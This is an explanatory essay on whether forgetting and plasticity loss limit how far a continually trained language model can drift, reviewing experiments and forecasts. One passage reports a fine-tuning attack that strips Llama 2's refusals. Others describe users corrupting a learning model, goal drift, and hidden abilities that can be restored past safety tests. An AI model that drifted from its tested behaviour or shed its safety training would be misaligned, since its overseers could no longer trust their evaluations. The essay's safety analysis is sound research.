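# Do forgetting and plasticity loss limit how far a continually trained model can drift?

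## What is the argument that a model cannot drift far by training on the job?

Continual learning is the area of machine learning concerned with systems that keep learning from new data after their first training, ideally without losing what they learned earlier. Most AI models in wide use do not work this way. A developer trains and tests a language model, then releases a fixed version that every user gets until the next release. Several companies and university groups are trying to build models that keep changing in use. Anyone who relies on the developer's tests will want to know how far such a model can drift, meaning how much its capabilities (what it can do when it tries) and propensities (what it tends to do unprompted) can change from those of the tested version.

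The argument rests on three premises. Training a neural network on new material damages what it learned earlier, long training can wear down its ability to learn, and a single copy working in one office gets little data to train on. If all three hold, a model that trains on the job should stay about as capable as it was when tested. No one seems to have published this argument in full, so the version below is a reconstruction from claims that researchers make separately.

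### What changes when a model learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network's output is useful. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's introduction to the subject, explains that a snapshot of the weights therefore captures what a model knows.

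The adjustment happens in small steps. A language model predicts the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word. The developer runs the model on some text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the predictions were bad. The developer's software then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight went up slightly. The list of all those answers is the gradient, written ∇L, and one gradient step moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

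w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old)

Here w stands for the weights, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this step a great many times on a huge body of text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and repeats the step on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use fine-tuning, along with reinforcement learning (training that rewards good outputs), to get a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

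Whether a model's weights change after release depends on its design. A frozen model's weights stay fixed, and it retains what a user tells it only for the length of the conversation. Many products add stored notes, which software saves in a database and supplies to the frozen model when they look relevant. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. In a model with online updates, data encountered in use changes the weights. Frontier models have mostly stayed frozen, but the coding company Cursor has retrained its Composer model on data from live use as often as every five hours. Google's experimental Titans design combines a frozen core with a small memory module whose weights change in real time when the input is surprising.

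The argument applies only to online weight updates. A model that accumulates notes can also come to behave differently from the tested version, and neither forgetting nor plasticity loss limits this change, because the weights stay the same.

Some AI safety researchers use a definition that covers both cases. They call an agent an effective continual learner to the extent that it updates constantly and persistently during deployment, learns useful things efficiently from those updates, and does not catastrophically forget what it could do before. The argument for limited drift is that a model that learns in its weights cannot both keep learning efficiently and retain its old abilities for long.

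### Forgetting and the loss of plasticity

Forgetting is a loss of performance on earlier tasks or data caused by training on new data. Researchers call it catastrophic when it is sudden and large. The usual starting point is a 1989 paper by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, who taught a small network the sums that involve the number one and then the sums that involve two. After learning the second set, the network could no longer do the first. Children who learn the sums in that order don't forget the first set in this way.

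The reason lies in the gradient step. The same weights serve many abilities at once, and a step that lowers the loss on new data takes no account of the old. For a small step, the effect on the old loss is roughly

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

The dot product in the brackets is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and training on the new task then lowers the old loss too. When it is negative, the old loss rises. When it is close to zero, the old loss barely changes. So not every update harms the old task. The harm depends on how much the old and new tasks conflict, and on whether the network has spare capacity, meaning room to store new information without overwriting what is there.

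Sources disagree about how reassuring that is. Transformer describes forgetting as just as inevitable in modern language models as in the early toy networks, and mentions some evidence that it may be worse in larger models. But Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton has an interest in the matter because he just co-founded a company to build agents that never stop learning.

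Plasticity loss is a decline, caused by earlier training, in how well or how quickly a network learns new data under a fixed training budget. In principle, a network could lose plasticity without forgetting anything, or forget each task while still learning the next as fast as ever.

Forgetting and plasticity loss are hard to fix together. Letting the weights change easily helps a network learn quickly but also makes it overwrite old knowledge quickly, while restricting those changes protects old knowledge but makes new learning harder. This is called the stability-plasticity dilemma. Human brains seem to avoid much of it by using two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes gradually. Ordinary language models have no such division, but the brain's example suggests that the dilemma comes from particular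 designs rather than from learning itself.

### The argument in four steps

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Each online update costs the model some of its old abilities (forgetting).
2. Each online update makes the next one less effective (plasticity loss).
3. Each deployed copy sees little data to learn from (per-instance data).
4. Therefore the capability that a model gains from online updates levels off near the level at which it was tested.

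The premises are slightly at odds. A copy that sees hardly any data will make only a few small updates, so forgetting and plasticity loss have little chance to build up. A more charitable reading is that the argument covers two cases. The copy gains little when data is scarce because it has little to learn from, and when data is plentiful, it trains for so long that the resulting damage cancels the gain.

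Even so, (4) needs more than the three premises as they stand. Write C₀ for the tested capability, g for what an update adds and c for what it destroys. After T updates the model stands at

C_T = C₀ + (g₁ − c₁) + (g₂ − c₂) + … + (g_T − c_T)

and (4) requires that this sum stay close to C₀ however large T becomes. Diminishing returns do not guarantee that. Suppose the first update adds one point net of losses, and each later update adds 10 percent less than the one before. All the updates together can then never add more than ten points. But suppose the second update adds half a point, the third a third of a point, the hundredth a hundredth. Returns diminish here as well, and yet there is no ceiling: the total is about 7.5 points after a thousand updates, about 14.4 after a million, and it goes on rising. Even where a ceiling exists it may be a high one. With a decline of 1 percent per update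 in place of 10, the ceiling is a hundred points. Everything therefore turns on measured rates, and "each update makes the next less effective" gives no rate.

The argument also requires the losses to be hard to avoid. If they were fixed and unavoidable, a model with shrinking gains would improve for a while and then get worse, and a sensible operator would go back to the best earlier copy. But developers can already reduce forgetting by mixing old data into the new (replay) or by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them (a low-rank adapter). Transformer compares the adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are good for modifying recipes but a poor way to turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. If that is right, adapters reduce forgetting but also limit how far the model can change, which would support the argument that it cannot drift far.

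Premise (3) has a different weakness, since it holds only while copies learn separately. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who writes about AI, points out that models, unlike people, could combine what all their copies learn, so one AI would in effect learn every job in the economy at once. Patel expects the returns to fall as more copies do the same work. But premise (3) no longer holds if a developer trains one set of weights on all users' data and gives them all the updated model, regardless of what any single copy saw.

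### Four things "limit" could mean

In this argument, "limit" can refer to at least four quantities, and evidence about one may be of little use in judging the others.

The argument's premises apply best to average capability. If a model improves at its new work and gets worse at everything else, its average score over a broad set of tests may well stay flat or fall.

A model's best skill can improve even as its average falls. If a model scores 50 on each of ten skills, and training on the job raises one to 90 while lowering the other nine to 45, the average slips from 50 to 49.5. Someone who tracked only the average would report no drift or a slight decline, and would miss the 40-point gain in a skill that people may worry about, such as breaking into computer systems. Forgetting limits how far a model can specialize only if the specialty depends on the skills being lost.

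Scarce data and declining plasticity might slow drift without stopping it, which would be a weaker limit than a cap on how far the model can drift. Slower drift still helps because it leaves time to retest the model, but then the safety comes from the retesting.

The argument looks most doubtful for changes in propensities, because forgetting is itself a form of drift. New training can overwrite, among other things, the late training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Transformer notes in passing that if models updated on every piece of user feedback, malicious users could easily make one racist, and enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its initial training too. Taken this way, premise (1) is a reason to expect a model's behaviour to change.

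### Who thinks learning on the job is a serious obstacle?

The public argument over continual learning has mostly been about whether models can be really useful without it, not how far it could make them drift. In a June 2025 essay, Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem". The essay drew on more than a hundred hours of trying to get language models to do simple editorial jobs such as tidying transcripts and picking clips. Patel rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and complained that they didn't improve, because users can't give them lasting feedback. The essay compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next. Patel thought that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily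 and quickly as a person does. Patel held the same view in December, writing in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that frontier systems still lacked "the critical core of learning".

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the emphasis on continual learning was "important and correct". He argued that people know very little compared with what a general AI would supposedly know, and that they rely on learning as they go. The system he has in mind to release is like a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows little and goes out and learns to be a programmer or a doctor.

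People at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, were less worried. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in the summer of 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed, and that the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In February 2026, Amodei gave Patel fuller reasons. He said that broad training already gives models wider knowledge than any person has. Models also learn within a conversation, which he described as like human learning on the job, but weaker and shorter-lived, and he noted that a million tokens of text would take a person days or weeks to read. He thought that broad training and learning within a conversation might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would provide most of what is needed even if they were not.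 He added that there was a good chance of solving continual learning as well within a year or two.

Some people between these camps think the obstacle is real but a matter of degree. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied to Patel that people on the job mostly notice when something went well or badly and adjust, which reinforcement learning could imitate. In Greenblatt's view, current models do this worse because they judge their own success poorly and learn less from each example, though they were improving at both. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario, put even odds on human-like online learning by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel, because he expected automated AI research to bring it forward. In the scenario, the first version is crude. Developers add a fine-tuning run every week and then every day, and more and more of the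 data comes from live work.

Patel's view has since moved much closer to Kokotajlo's. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel expects AIs as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said at least most of a decade. The estimate changed largely because of AI's rapid advance in mathematics and signs that AI is already accelerating AI research.

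This was a change in Patel's estimate of how soon AI researchers, human or artificial, will get past the obstacle, not a claim that models could already learn on the job. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still held that the missing learning abilities make models less productive, and remarked that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". By that measure, Douglas's forecast for 2026 had not come true with a month left in the year, though one user's editing work is a narrow test.

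### Does anyone make the safety argument?

None of these people argues for (4). In his original essay, Patel comes close to arguing the opposite. He writes that a model capable of online learning "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even with no further advance in algorithms, because its copies would pool what they learn. Greenblatt replies that learning well from few examples might take a great deal of computing power, but this would limit only how fast the model improves. Sutskever's fifteen-year-old is even harder to reconcile with (4), because the system would gain most of its eventual abilities after its release.

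Amodei, who has come closest to addressing the safety question, said in February 2026 that fixed weights had made alignment (getting an AI system to hold to the aims its developers intend) easier because each copy of an agent is the same, and that continual learning would bring new alignment problems. Amodei suggested that one way to keep AI systems safe might be not to let them learn continually at all. There would be little reason to propose this precaution if forgetting already kept such systems close to the tested version. Transformer reports that the computer scientist Yejin Choi likewise warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" once a model keeps learning.

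AI safety researchers disagreed widely in a small survey published in 2026, with the highest and lowest answers to each forecasting question 70 percentage points apart. The survey published answers from nine people, not all of whom answered every question, and its organisers called it a low-effort exercise. Five of seven put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50 percent, and three of those put it below 30 percent. Four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AIs, roughly those able to do most of the world's full-time jobs, would be continual learners.

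The survey's questions about drift concerned goals more than capability. Eight of nine respondents expected continual-learning agents built on language models to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected significant goal drift to follow in early transformative systems. Everyone who answered thought that continual learning would give attackers more opportunities to corrupt a model through fine-tuning. One respondent thought this danger was the reason AI companies had held back from continual learning, because a developer does not know what users will write and so cannot control what a model that learns from them will become.

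## How does a language model forget, and is what it forgets gone?

Premise (1) is that each online update makes a model lose some of its old abilities. The loss must be large and lasting to keep the model near its tested level. The arithmetic of a single training step explains why some updates cause this loss and others don't.

### One step on two weights

A small gradient step on a new task changes the old task's loss by roughly −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new). Over a short distance, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so a small change Δw in the weights changes the old loss by roughly its slope times the movement, ∇L_old · Δw. For a gradient step on the new task, Δw is −η ∇L_new.

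*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) uses the sign of this dot product to define transfer (positive) and interference (negative) between two examples.

A model with two weights is enough to show how new training can harm performance on an old task or leave it unharmed. The weights are (1, 0.5), and the model multiplies each of two inputs by the corresponding weight and adds the results. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error times the inputs. The old task is to answer 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). The model answers 1.5, so the error is −0.5, the loss is 0.125 and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.5).

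Suppose the new task is to answer 0 when the inputs are (1, 0). The model answers 1, so the new gradient is (1, 0), and the dot product is

(−0.5 × 1) + (−0.5 × 0) = −0.5

With η = 0.1, the formula predicts that one step will raise the old loss by 0.05. The step changes the weights to (0.9, 0.5). The model now outputs 1.4 on the old task, and the old loss is 0.18, a rise of 0.055. The new loss drops from 0.5 to 0.405. Because the gradients conflict, the step that improves the model on the new task makes it less accurate on the old one.

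Now let the new task be to answer 1.5 when the inputs are (1, −1). The model answers 0.5, the new gradient is (−1, 1), and the dot product is

(−0.5 × −1) + (−0.5 × 1) = 0

The step changes the weights to (1.1, 0.4). The loss on the new task falls from 0.5 to 0.32, but the model still answers exactly 1.5 on the old task. The old task depends on both weights, but their changes cancelled. So the distance the weights travel is a poor guide to the damage, which also depends on the direction they move.

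In a real model the dot product is a sum of billions of such terms, one per weight. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) separates the terms and bases a training rule on them. Engineers can also force the orthogonal case. The method in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) stores gradients from old tasks and removes any component along them from each new step. To first order, the step then doesn't harm those tasks, but tasks without a stored gradient aren't protected.

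*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives a limit on how much a small training step can raise the loss on old data, even if the step is badly aimed. The increase is at most proportional to the learning rate η times the square root of the loss on the new batch. Text that the model already predicts well can therefore do little harm. Surprising text can do more, but the model is also supposed to learn from it.

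### From one step to a whole run

When the model has learned the old task perfectly, the old gradient is zero, so the formula predicts no forgetting. If the weights in the example start instead at (1, 1), where the old answer is exactly right, and the model trains to answer 0 to (1, 0), the first step raises the old loss by only 0.005. But further training moves the first weight toward zero, and by the time the model has learned the new task, the old loss is 0.5, a hundred times what it was after the first step.

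In *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, Su and Zhang (2026) met the same difficulty in language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (weights). They built a more elaborate first-order model to predict how small changes to the weights would affect individual facts. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.974 to 0.998, but five preregistered predictions of forgetting all failed. In the smallest language model, forgetting a fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had checked. The derivation explains why forgetting happens, but only experiments can show how much forgetting a long training run causes.

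Experiments also show that the operator has some control over how much a model forgets. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models on English and then on Spanish until they reached a fixed Spanish loss. Models that learned Spanish at a lower learning rate forgot less English, but below a certain rate, lowering it further made training longer without reducing forgetting.

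### Tokens that the new text never uses

Developers seldom use the plain gradient step. A common choice is an optimizer called Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. It then moves the weight by

Δw = −η m / (√v + ε)

Here ε is a tiny number, normally 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. The step's direction now depends partly on gradients from earlier steps, when the weights were different.

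Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson (2026), in *A Step Towards Forgetting*, studied how this affects old answers. They trained three small language models to judge the sentiment of a text, and then to sort news stories by topic. In all 18 runs, the total probability of the two old answer words fell, but in 16 of them the model got better at picking the right one of the two. Three runs with Pythia-410M, from a family of open research models, ended with zero accuracy on the old task when the model could answer with any token. When it could choose only between the two old answers, accuracy was between 63 and 81 percent, so the model could still do much of the task but had stopped giving answers of the right kind. The researchers also replayed 13 runs step by step. In each, the stored gradients on balance lowered the probability of the old answers, while the current gradient pushed it up.

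Adam's division by √v has a larger effect. If a gradient keeps the same size and sign, m and √v are nearly equal in size, so the weight moves by about η per step however small the gradient is. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traces a large share of forgetting to this effect.

The damage occurs in the last layer, a table with one row of numbers, called an output embedding, for each token in the model's vocabulary. The model compares each row with h, its internal summary of the text so far, to get a score for each token, then converts the scores into probabilities. When a token t does not come next, the gradient for its row is p_t h, where p_t is the probability the model gave it, and the training step lowers its score a little. When a token does come next, the step raises its score. In ordinary training tokens get both kinds of update, but when an English-trained model continues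 its training on Korean text, many English tokens never come next, so every update to their rows lowers their scores.

These pushes are tiny and would hardly matter under plain gradient descent, but Adam enlarges them. A steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a typical size for the output rows in these experiments, moves a weight by 0.83η per step, while a gradient a million times larger moves it by about η.

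Han and colleagues tested the explanation by freezing one group of weights at a time while the models trained on Korean. Freezing the output rows with the smallest gradients prevented 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting in five of the six settings, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network prevented 0.4 to 12.3 percent in those five settings. In the sixth, the smallest model collapsed at its usual learning rate.

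To reduce the forgetting, Han and colleagues raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output table alone, so that the same steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸ moves a weight by only about η/2000. They tried this on eight models from four families, with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. In the seven that trained stably, it removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting, with no loss of learning beyond the usual variation between runs. But when they repeated the Pythia-410M test with six runs, two recovered little and learned Korean poorly.

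How much this matters depends on the new text. Pythia-410M's loss on old text rose by 0.04 nats after training on mathematics, 0.08 after code and 0.66 after Korean. (Nats are a unit of loss, and a rise of 0.66 means the model gives the correct token about half the probability it did before.) The loss rose more when more of the tokens in the old text were rare in the new text. That share was 34 percent for mathematics, 56 percent for code and 63 percent for Korean. When the new data was a set of English instructions, the change to ε removed only 6 to 15 percent of the forgetting. An assistant that learns from English-language office work is probably closer to that case than to the Korean one, so it would benefit less from the change.

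Even so, the result casts doubt on premise (1), because much of the forgetting that seemed to be caused by learning Korean came from a default optimizer setting.

It is less clear how forgetting changes as models grow. In the Korean tests, forgetting fell from 0.66 nats at 410 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion, but the larger models also saw far fewer tokens per parameter, and they forgot more when trained for longer. A researcher's essay, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that large pretrained models suffer much less interference than the small networks of older experiments, because otherwise developers could not train them in successive stages on very different data. But Transformer mentioned evidence that forgetting may get worse with size. The Korean tests can't resolve this disagreement because model size and tokens per parameter varied together.

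### Twenty invented facts

A long training run on Korean text is one large change of subject, whereas a model that trains on the job would more likely learn many small things one after another. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested the simplest version of this by writing twenty invented facts into Qwen3 models, one at a time.

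One such fact was that zorvathine, a metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. Most of the facts contradicted what the models had learned about the world, so the models could not have predicted them. The researchers trained a new low-rank adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next, so every fact after the first was added to a model that earlier facts had already changed.

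The study compared two ways of teaching a model a fact. In repeated-statement training, the model saw the same sentence repeatedly in two fixed formats. In varied-example training, it saw 24 treatments of the fact: rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a small scenario, and contrasts with the common belief it contradicts.

The test questions were new to the model. Some required it to recall or paraphrase the fact, and others required it to apply the fact, for example to decide whether a zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading accepted only the conclusion the question called for, while lenient grading also accepted a statement of the fact. Without any training, Qwen3-4B got 4 percent of the questions right under lenient grading, and 91 percent when the fact was in its prompt.

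After a single write, models trained on repeated statements could recite a fact but often could not use it. Their lenient scores were 26 to 28 points above their strict ones, compared with 3 to 4 points for models trained on varied examples. The difference between the two methods was much larger after all twenty writes. Strict accuracy on questions about the first nineteen facts was 1 percent when every fact was taught through repeated statements and 46 percent when every fact was taught through varied examples. On a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent.

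The researchers also tried distillation, which trains the model to answer without the fact in its prompt the way it would if the fact were there. This left accuracy at 13 percent when the training answers were written in advance, and at 27 to 31 percent when the model being trained generated them itself.

O'Neill and colleagues found that how well a model retained a fact depended on how it was taught later facts, while the way it was taught the original fact made no clear difference. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, using either repeated statements or varied examples, and chose the method for the original and later facts independently. When the later facts were taught by repetition, the model correctly answered 9.0 percent of questions about an original fact learned by repetition and 7.8 percent about one learned from varied examples. When the later facts were taught through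 varied examples, these figures rose to 47.8 and 44.2 percent, an average gain of 37.6 points. The experiment therefore gave no clear evidence that varied examples store a fact more firmly.

The reason later repetition does so much damage is still uncertain. Training on the repeated sentence produced a larger net change in the weights than the same number of steps on varied examples, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for this. Varied examples may therefore do less damage partly because they change the weights less.

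Another remedy, suggested by the two-weight example, is to make successive updates orthogonal. The researchers tried this with O-LoRA, which penalizes a new adapter for using the same input directions as earlier adapters. The penalty cut the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. But accuracy on questions that required using the earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it, a difference too small to show a benefit over three runs. One likely reason is that the adapters barely overlapped even without the penalty. Another is that keeping adapters orthogonal to one another does not make a new update orthogonal to the gradient of an old fact, which the derivation requires.

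Even with the better method, the model's score on a small test of mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following fell from 81 to 62 percent after training on varied examples of twenty facts. That is a large loss for so few facts, and it is good evidence for premise (1) when someone trains a model on one thing at a time without old data.

In the last part of the experiment, O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability that the model gave to a plain statement of each fact. In 54 cases, a model taught by repetition failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median of these cases, the statement had still kept 69 percent of the gain in log-probability that it received when the model first learned it. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact that the model had learned later. These results mean that a score of zero was a bad measure of what was left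 in the weights. They do not prove that the old facts were recoverable, since the researchers measured only one sentence per fact and did not try to bring the answers back.

### Erased, or out of reach?

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to recover answers that a model had forgotten. They first trained the model on statements about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and then on questions and answers about the same people. Next they trained it on data about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent.

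To find out whether the facts had gone, they retrained the model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining questions contained none of the answers in the test, so a model that had really lost those facts would have scored close to zero. It scored nearly 100 percent if the retraining came during the first 150 steps on the new people, and 96 percent if it came at the very end. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting. In their account the model keeps the knowledge but loses what they call task alignment, the ability to apply its knowledge to the task at hand. (The term has nothing to do with aligning an AI system with its developers' aims.)

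They found the same pattern in a safety test. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat initially refused every harmful request in a standard set. After ten passes over ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, it refused none. The researchers then trained it for ten passes on ten harmful instructions paired with refusals that the original model had written, and its safety score rose back to about 99 percent.

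In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose home towns, employers and other details came from separate lists. Then they trained it only on new people whose details came from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed, then partly recovered even though the network never saw group A again, and finally declined slowly and permanently.

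Their explanation is that questions of the same type share most of their wording, so training on the new people shifts the network's internal representation of all such questions in a common direction, toward the new answers. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the whole group has moved to a region where the network produces the new answers. When the researchers subtracted the common shift, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline came from separate small changes to each fact, which are the only changes that erase anything. The common shift partly reverses once the network has learned the new facts individually, because it then starts to interfere with them.

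Palit and colleagues found much the same in OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, using 422 real facts it already knew. When the model trained on invented people with random details, its recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered by itself. When it trained on real products and their manufacturers, recall collapsed and did not recover. In both cases, deleting the single strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix undid most of the collapse, whereas deleting a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but at equal accuracy on those facts, the edited model still recalled more old ones than the unedited model. The experiment covers one model, and the researchers chose new answers that did not overlap with the old ones, which favours the common shift.

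Han and colleagues also tried to undo forgetting by editing the output rows that had drifted, but recovered less than 5 percent of what was lost. In their account, the output table also picks up changes during training that compensate for the drift and protect old abilities. Because both kinds of change are in the same table, a later edit either erases the compensating changes or leaves them without the drift they offset. Palit and colleagues edited the body of the network instead, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that material can survive in the weights even when a particular edit fails to recover it. Neither edit replaces retraining, which lets all the parts readjust together.

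### How long does forgotten material stay recoverable?

Old knowledge does degrade if training on new material continues for long enough. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how long this takes. They trained small networks on an artificial grammar, then continued training on text that used only half of its rules. The networks soon stopped producing the missing rules, but they could still interpret those rules in text for orders of magnitude longer. Their internal representations started to fail only after that.

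Lowering the learning rate η delays erasure more than suppression. Suppression comes from a steady push in one direction, so the number of steps it takes is proportional to 1/η. Erasure comes from random jitter in the updates, which covers a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so the time to erasure is proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a third triples the number of steps needed to suppress the old behaviour but multiplies the number needed to erase it by nine. A model trained at a lower learning rate therefore has a longer period in which its old abilities are hidden but intact. A pull toward the original weights can postpone erasure further or, if it is strong enough, prevent it.

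Luo and colleagues also tested recovery by retraining. After suppression but before erasure, the networks relearned missing rules much faster than a fresh network could, except at the simplest level. After erasure, they had lost most of that advantage and were slower than a fresh network at most levels. A model that had learned English and French and then trained only on English showed the same pattern. It stopped writing French in well under 100 steps. It recovered at once if French returned to the training data before its representations began to fail, but relearned much more slowly if French returned later. These are small models, and tests on larger models that write code showed the separation between suppression and erasure only in limited cases. It is unknown how many steps a frontier model would take to reach the point of no return.

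*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) measures how much faster a model learns a fact it once knew. Zhou taught invented facts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained it on about 3,000 other facts until it had partly forgotten the invented ones, and then taught each invented fact again. For comparison, Zhou used facts whose names and answers the model had seen equally often, but never together. The model relearned the once-known facts faster than the comparison facts, but saved only about 0.7 of a training step, or 18 percent of the roughly four steps that a brand-new fact needed.

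This seems at odds with the near-total recovery that Zheng and colleagues saw because the experiments measure different things. Zhou retrained the model on the same fact being tested, and a single fact takes so little training to learn that there is hardly any training to save. Zheng and colleagues retrained on some facts and recovered others that were not in the retraining data. The large savings in training seem to come from restoring access to a whole body of knowledge at once. Relearning an isolated fact takes nearly as much training as learning it the first time.

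### What this does to premise (1)

The ledger in the previous section subtracted a loss c from every gain g. That loss now has two parts, so write c = h + e, where h is what the update hides and e is what it erases. An ordinary test measures the sum. In the experiment with invented people, accuracy on the old questions stood at about 20 percent when training ended, so the apparent loss was around 80 points. Brief retraining brought it to 96 percent, so about 76 of those points were hidden and only about 4 erased. (The researchers scored the recovered answers more strictly, so if anything this overstates the erasure.)

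Forgetting limits drift only to the extent that lost abilities are permanently gone or hard to recover. If a few examples and a few minutes of training can restore them, forgetting places almost no limit on what the model can become. An operator who notices that a model has lost its French can retrain it on a few French examples, and someone with worse intentions can do the same for a skill that a safety test failed to find. A low score after an update therefore doesn't establish what the model could do after a little more training. A limit on drift protects people only if it holds against someone willing to do that training.

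Premise (1) still has some force in two situations. The first is when nobody maintains the model. Suppressed abilities stay suppressed until something restores them, so a model that trains for months on one narrow job may be worse at everything else in the meantime. The second is long training at a high learning rate with no old data, which eventually erases abilities instead of only suppressing them. Both situations depend on choices an operator can change, so forgetting is more a sign of careless training than a limit on what training can do.

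Recovery by brief retraining assumes that the network can still learn at a normal speed. If it lost that ability over long training, hidden knowledge would take much more training to recover, and forgetting would be a much firmer limit than it appears here.

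## Do models lose the ability to learn?

Premise (2), that each online update makes the next one less effective, depends on plasticity loss. Researchers have known about plasticity loss in small networks for more than two decades, but until 2026 nobody had worked out how a language model's size affects when it sets in.

### Measuring the ability to learn

Researchers can measure plasticity by giving a network a long series of tasks and recording how well it learns each one as it arrives. If it does worse on the thousandth task than on the tenth, it has lost plasticity. This online method works only if the tasks are equally hard, and bodies of real text rarely are. Researchers can instead use a probe. At intervals, they copy the network's weights, train the copy on a task that the original never sees, record how well it learns, and delete the copy. The probe task is the same every time, so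 a worse result cannot come from a harder task.

A common probe score is the area under the curve of the copy's loss against training steps. This area is small when the loss falls quickly, but also when the copy knows something useful before the probe starts, even if it then learns no faster. Growing knowledge can therefore hide a decline in the ability to learn.

It also matters whether a network is scored on its training examples or on new ones. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) treat fitting training examples and generalizing to new ones as separate abilities, because a network that can still memorize its training examples may no longer learn the pattern behind them.

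### Two thousand pairs of pictures

The best-known evidence comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They took 1,000 classes of labelled photographs from ImageNet and trained a network to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. They trained it on 1,200 pictures, tested it on 200 new ones and then moved on to another pair. There are about half a million possible pairs, so they could continue for as long as they liked without the tasks getting harder.

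On the early pairs, the network got up to 88 percent of the test pictures right. By the 2,000th pair, it did about as well as a linear model (one with no hidden layers) or worse. Changing the learning rate affected when the decline began but did not prevent it.

Dohare and colleagues found a milder effect in a network that learned 100 classes of pictures, five at a time. The network kept training on all the earlier classes, so forgetting could not explain a drop in accuracy. At each stage, they compared it with a fresh network trained on the same classes. The experienced network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 classes and ended with 5 percent lower accuracy.

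The worst case was a simulated ant trained to walk by reinforcement learning. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Its surroundings had not changed, but a reinforcement learner's behaviour produces its training data, so the data changes whenever the behaviour does.

To look for causes, Dohare and colleagues trained simpler networks on 800 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Three things changed as learning got worse:

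- Some units died. The units in these networks output zero when their total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient through the unit is zero too, and training cannot revive it. Up to a quarter of the units ended this way.
- The weights grew. Large weights tend to make the loss change steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, so a step small enough to be safe in the steep directions makes little progress in the rest.
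- The units became more alike, which left the network with fewer distinct features to build on.

None of the three changes alone explained all of the plasticity loss. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, increased plasticity loss without making any of the three much worse. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues suggest that by the time a new task starts, the loss surface has become flat in most of the directions that matter, so gradient descent has little slope to follow.

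### Replacing idle units

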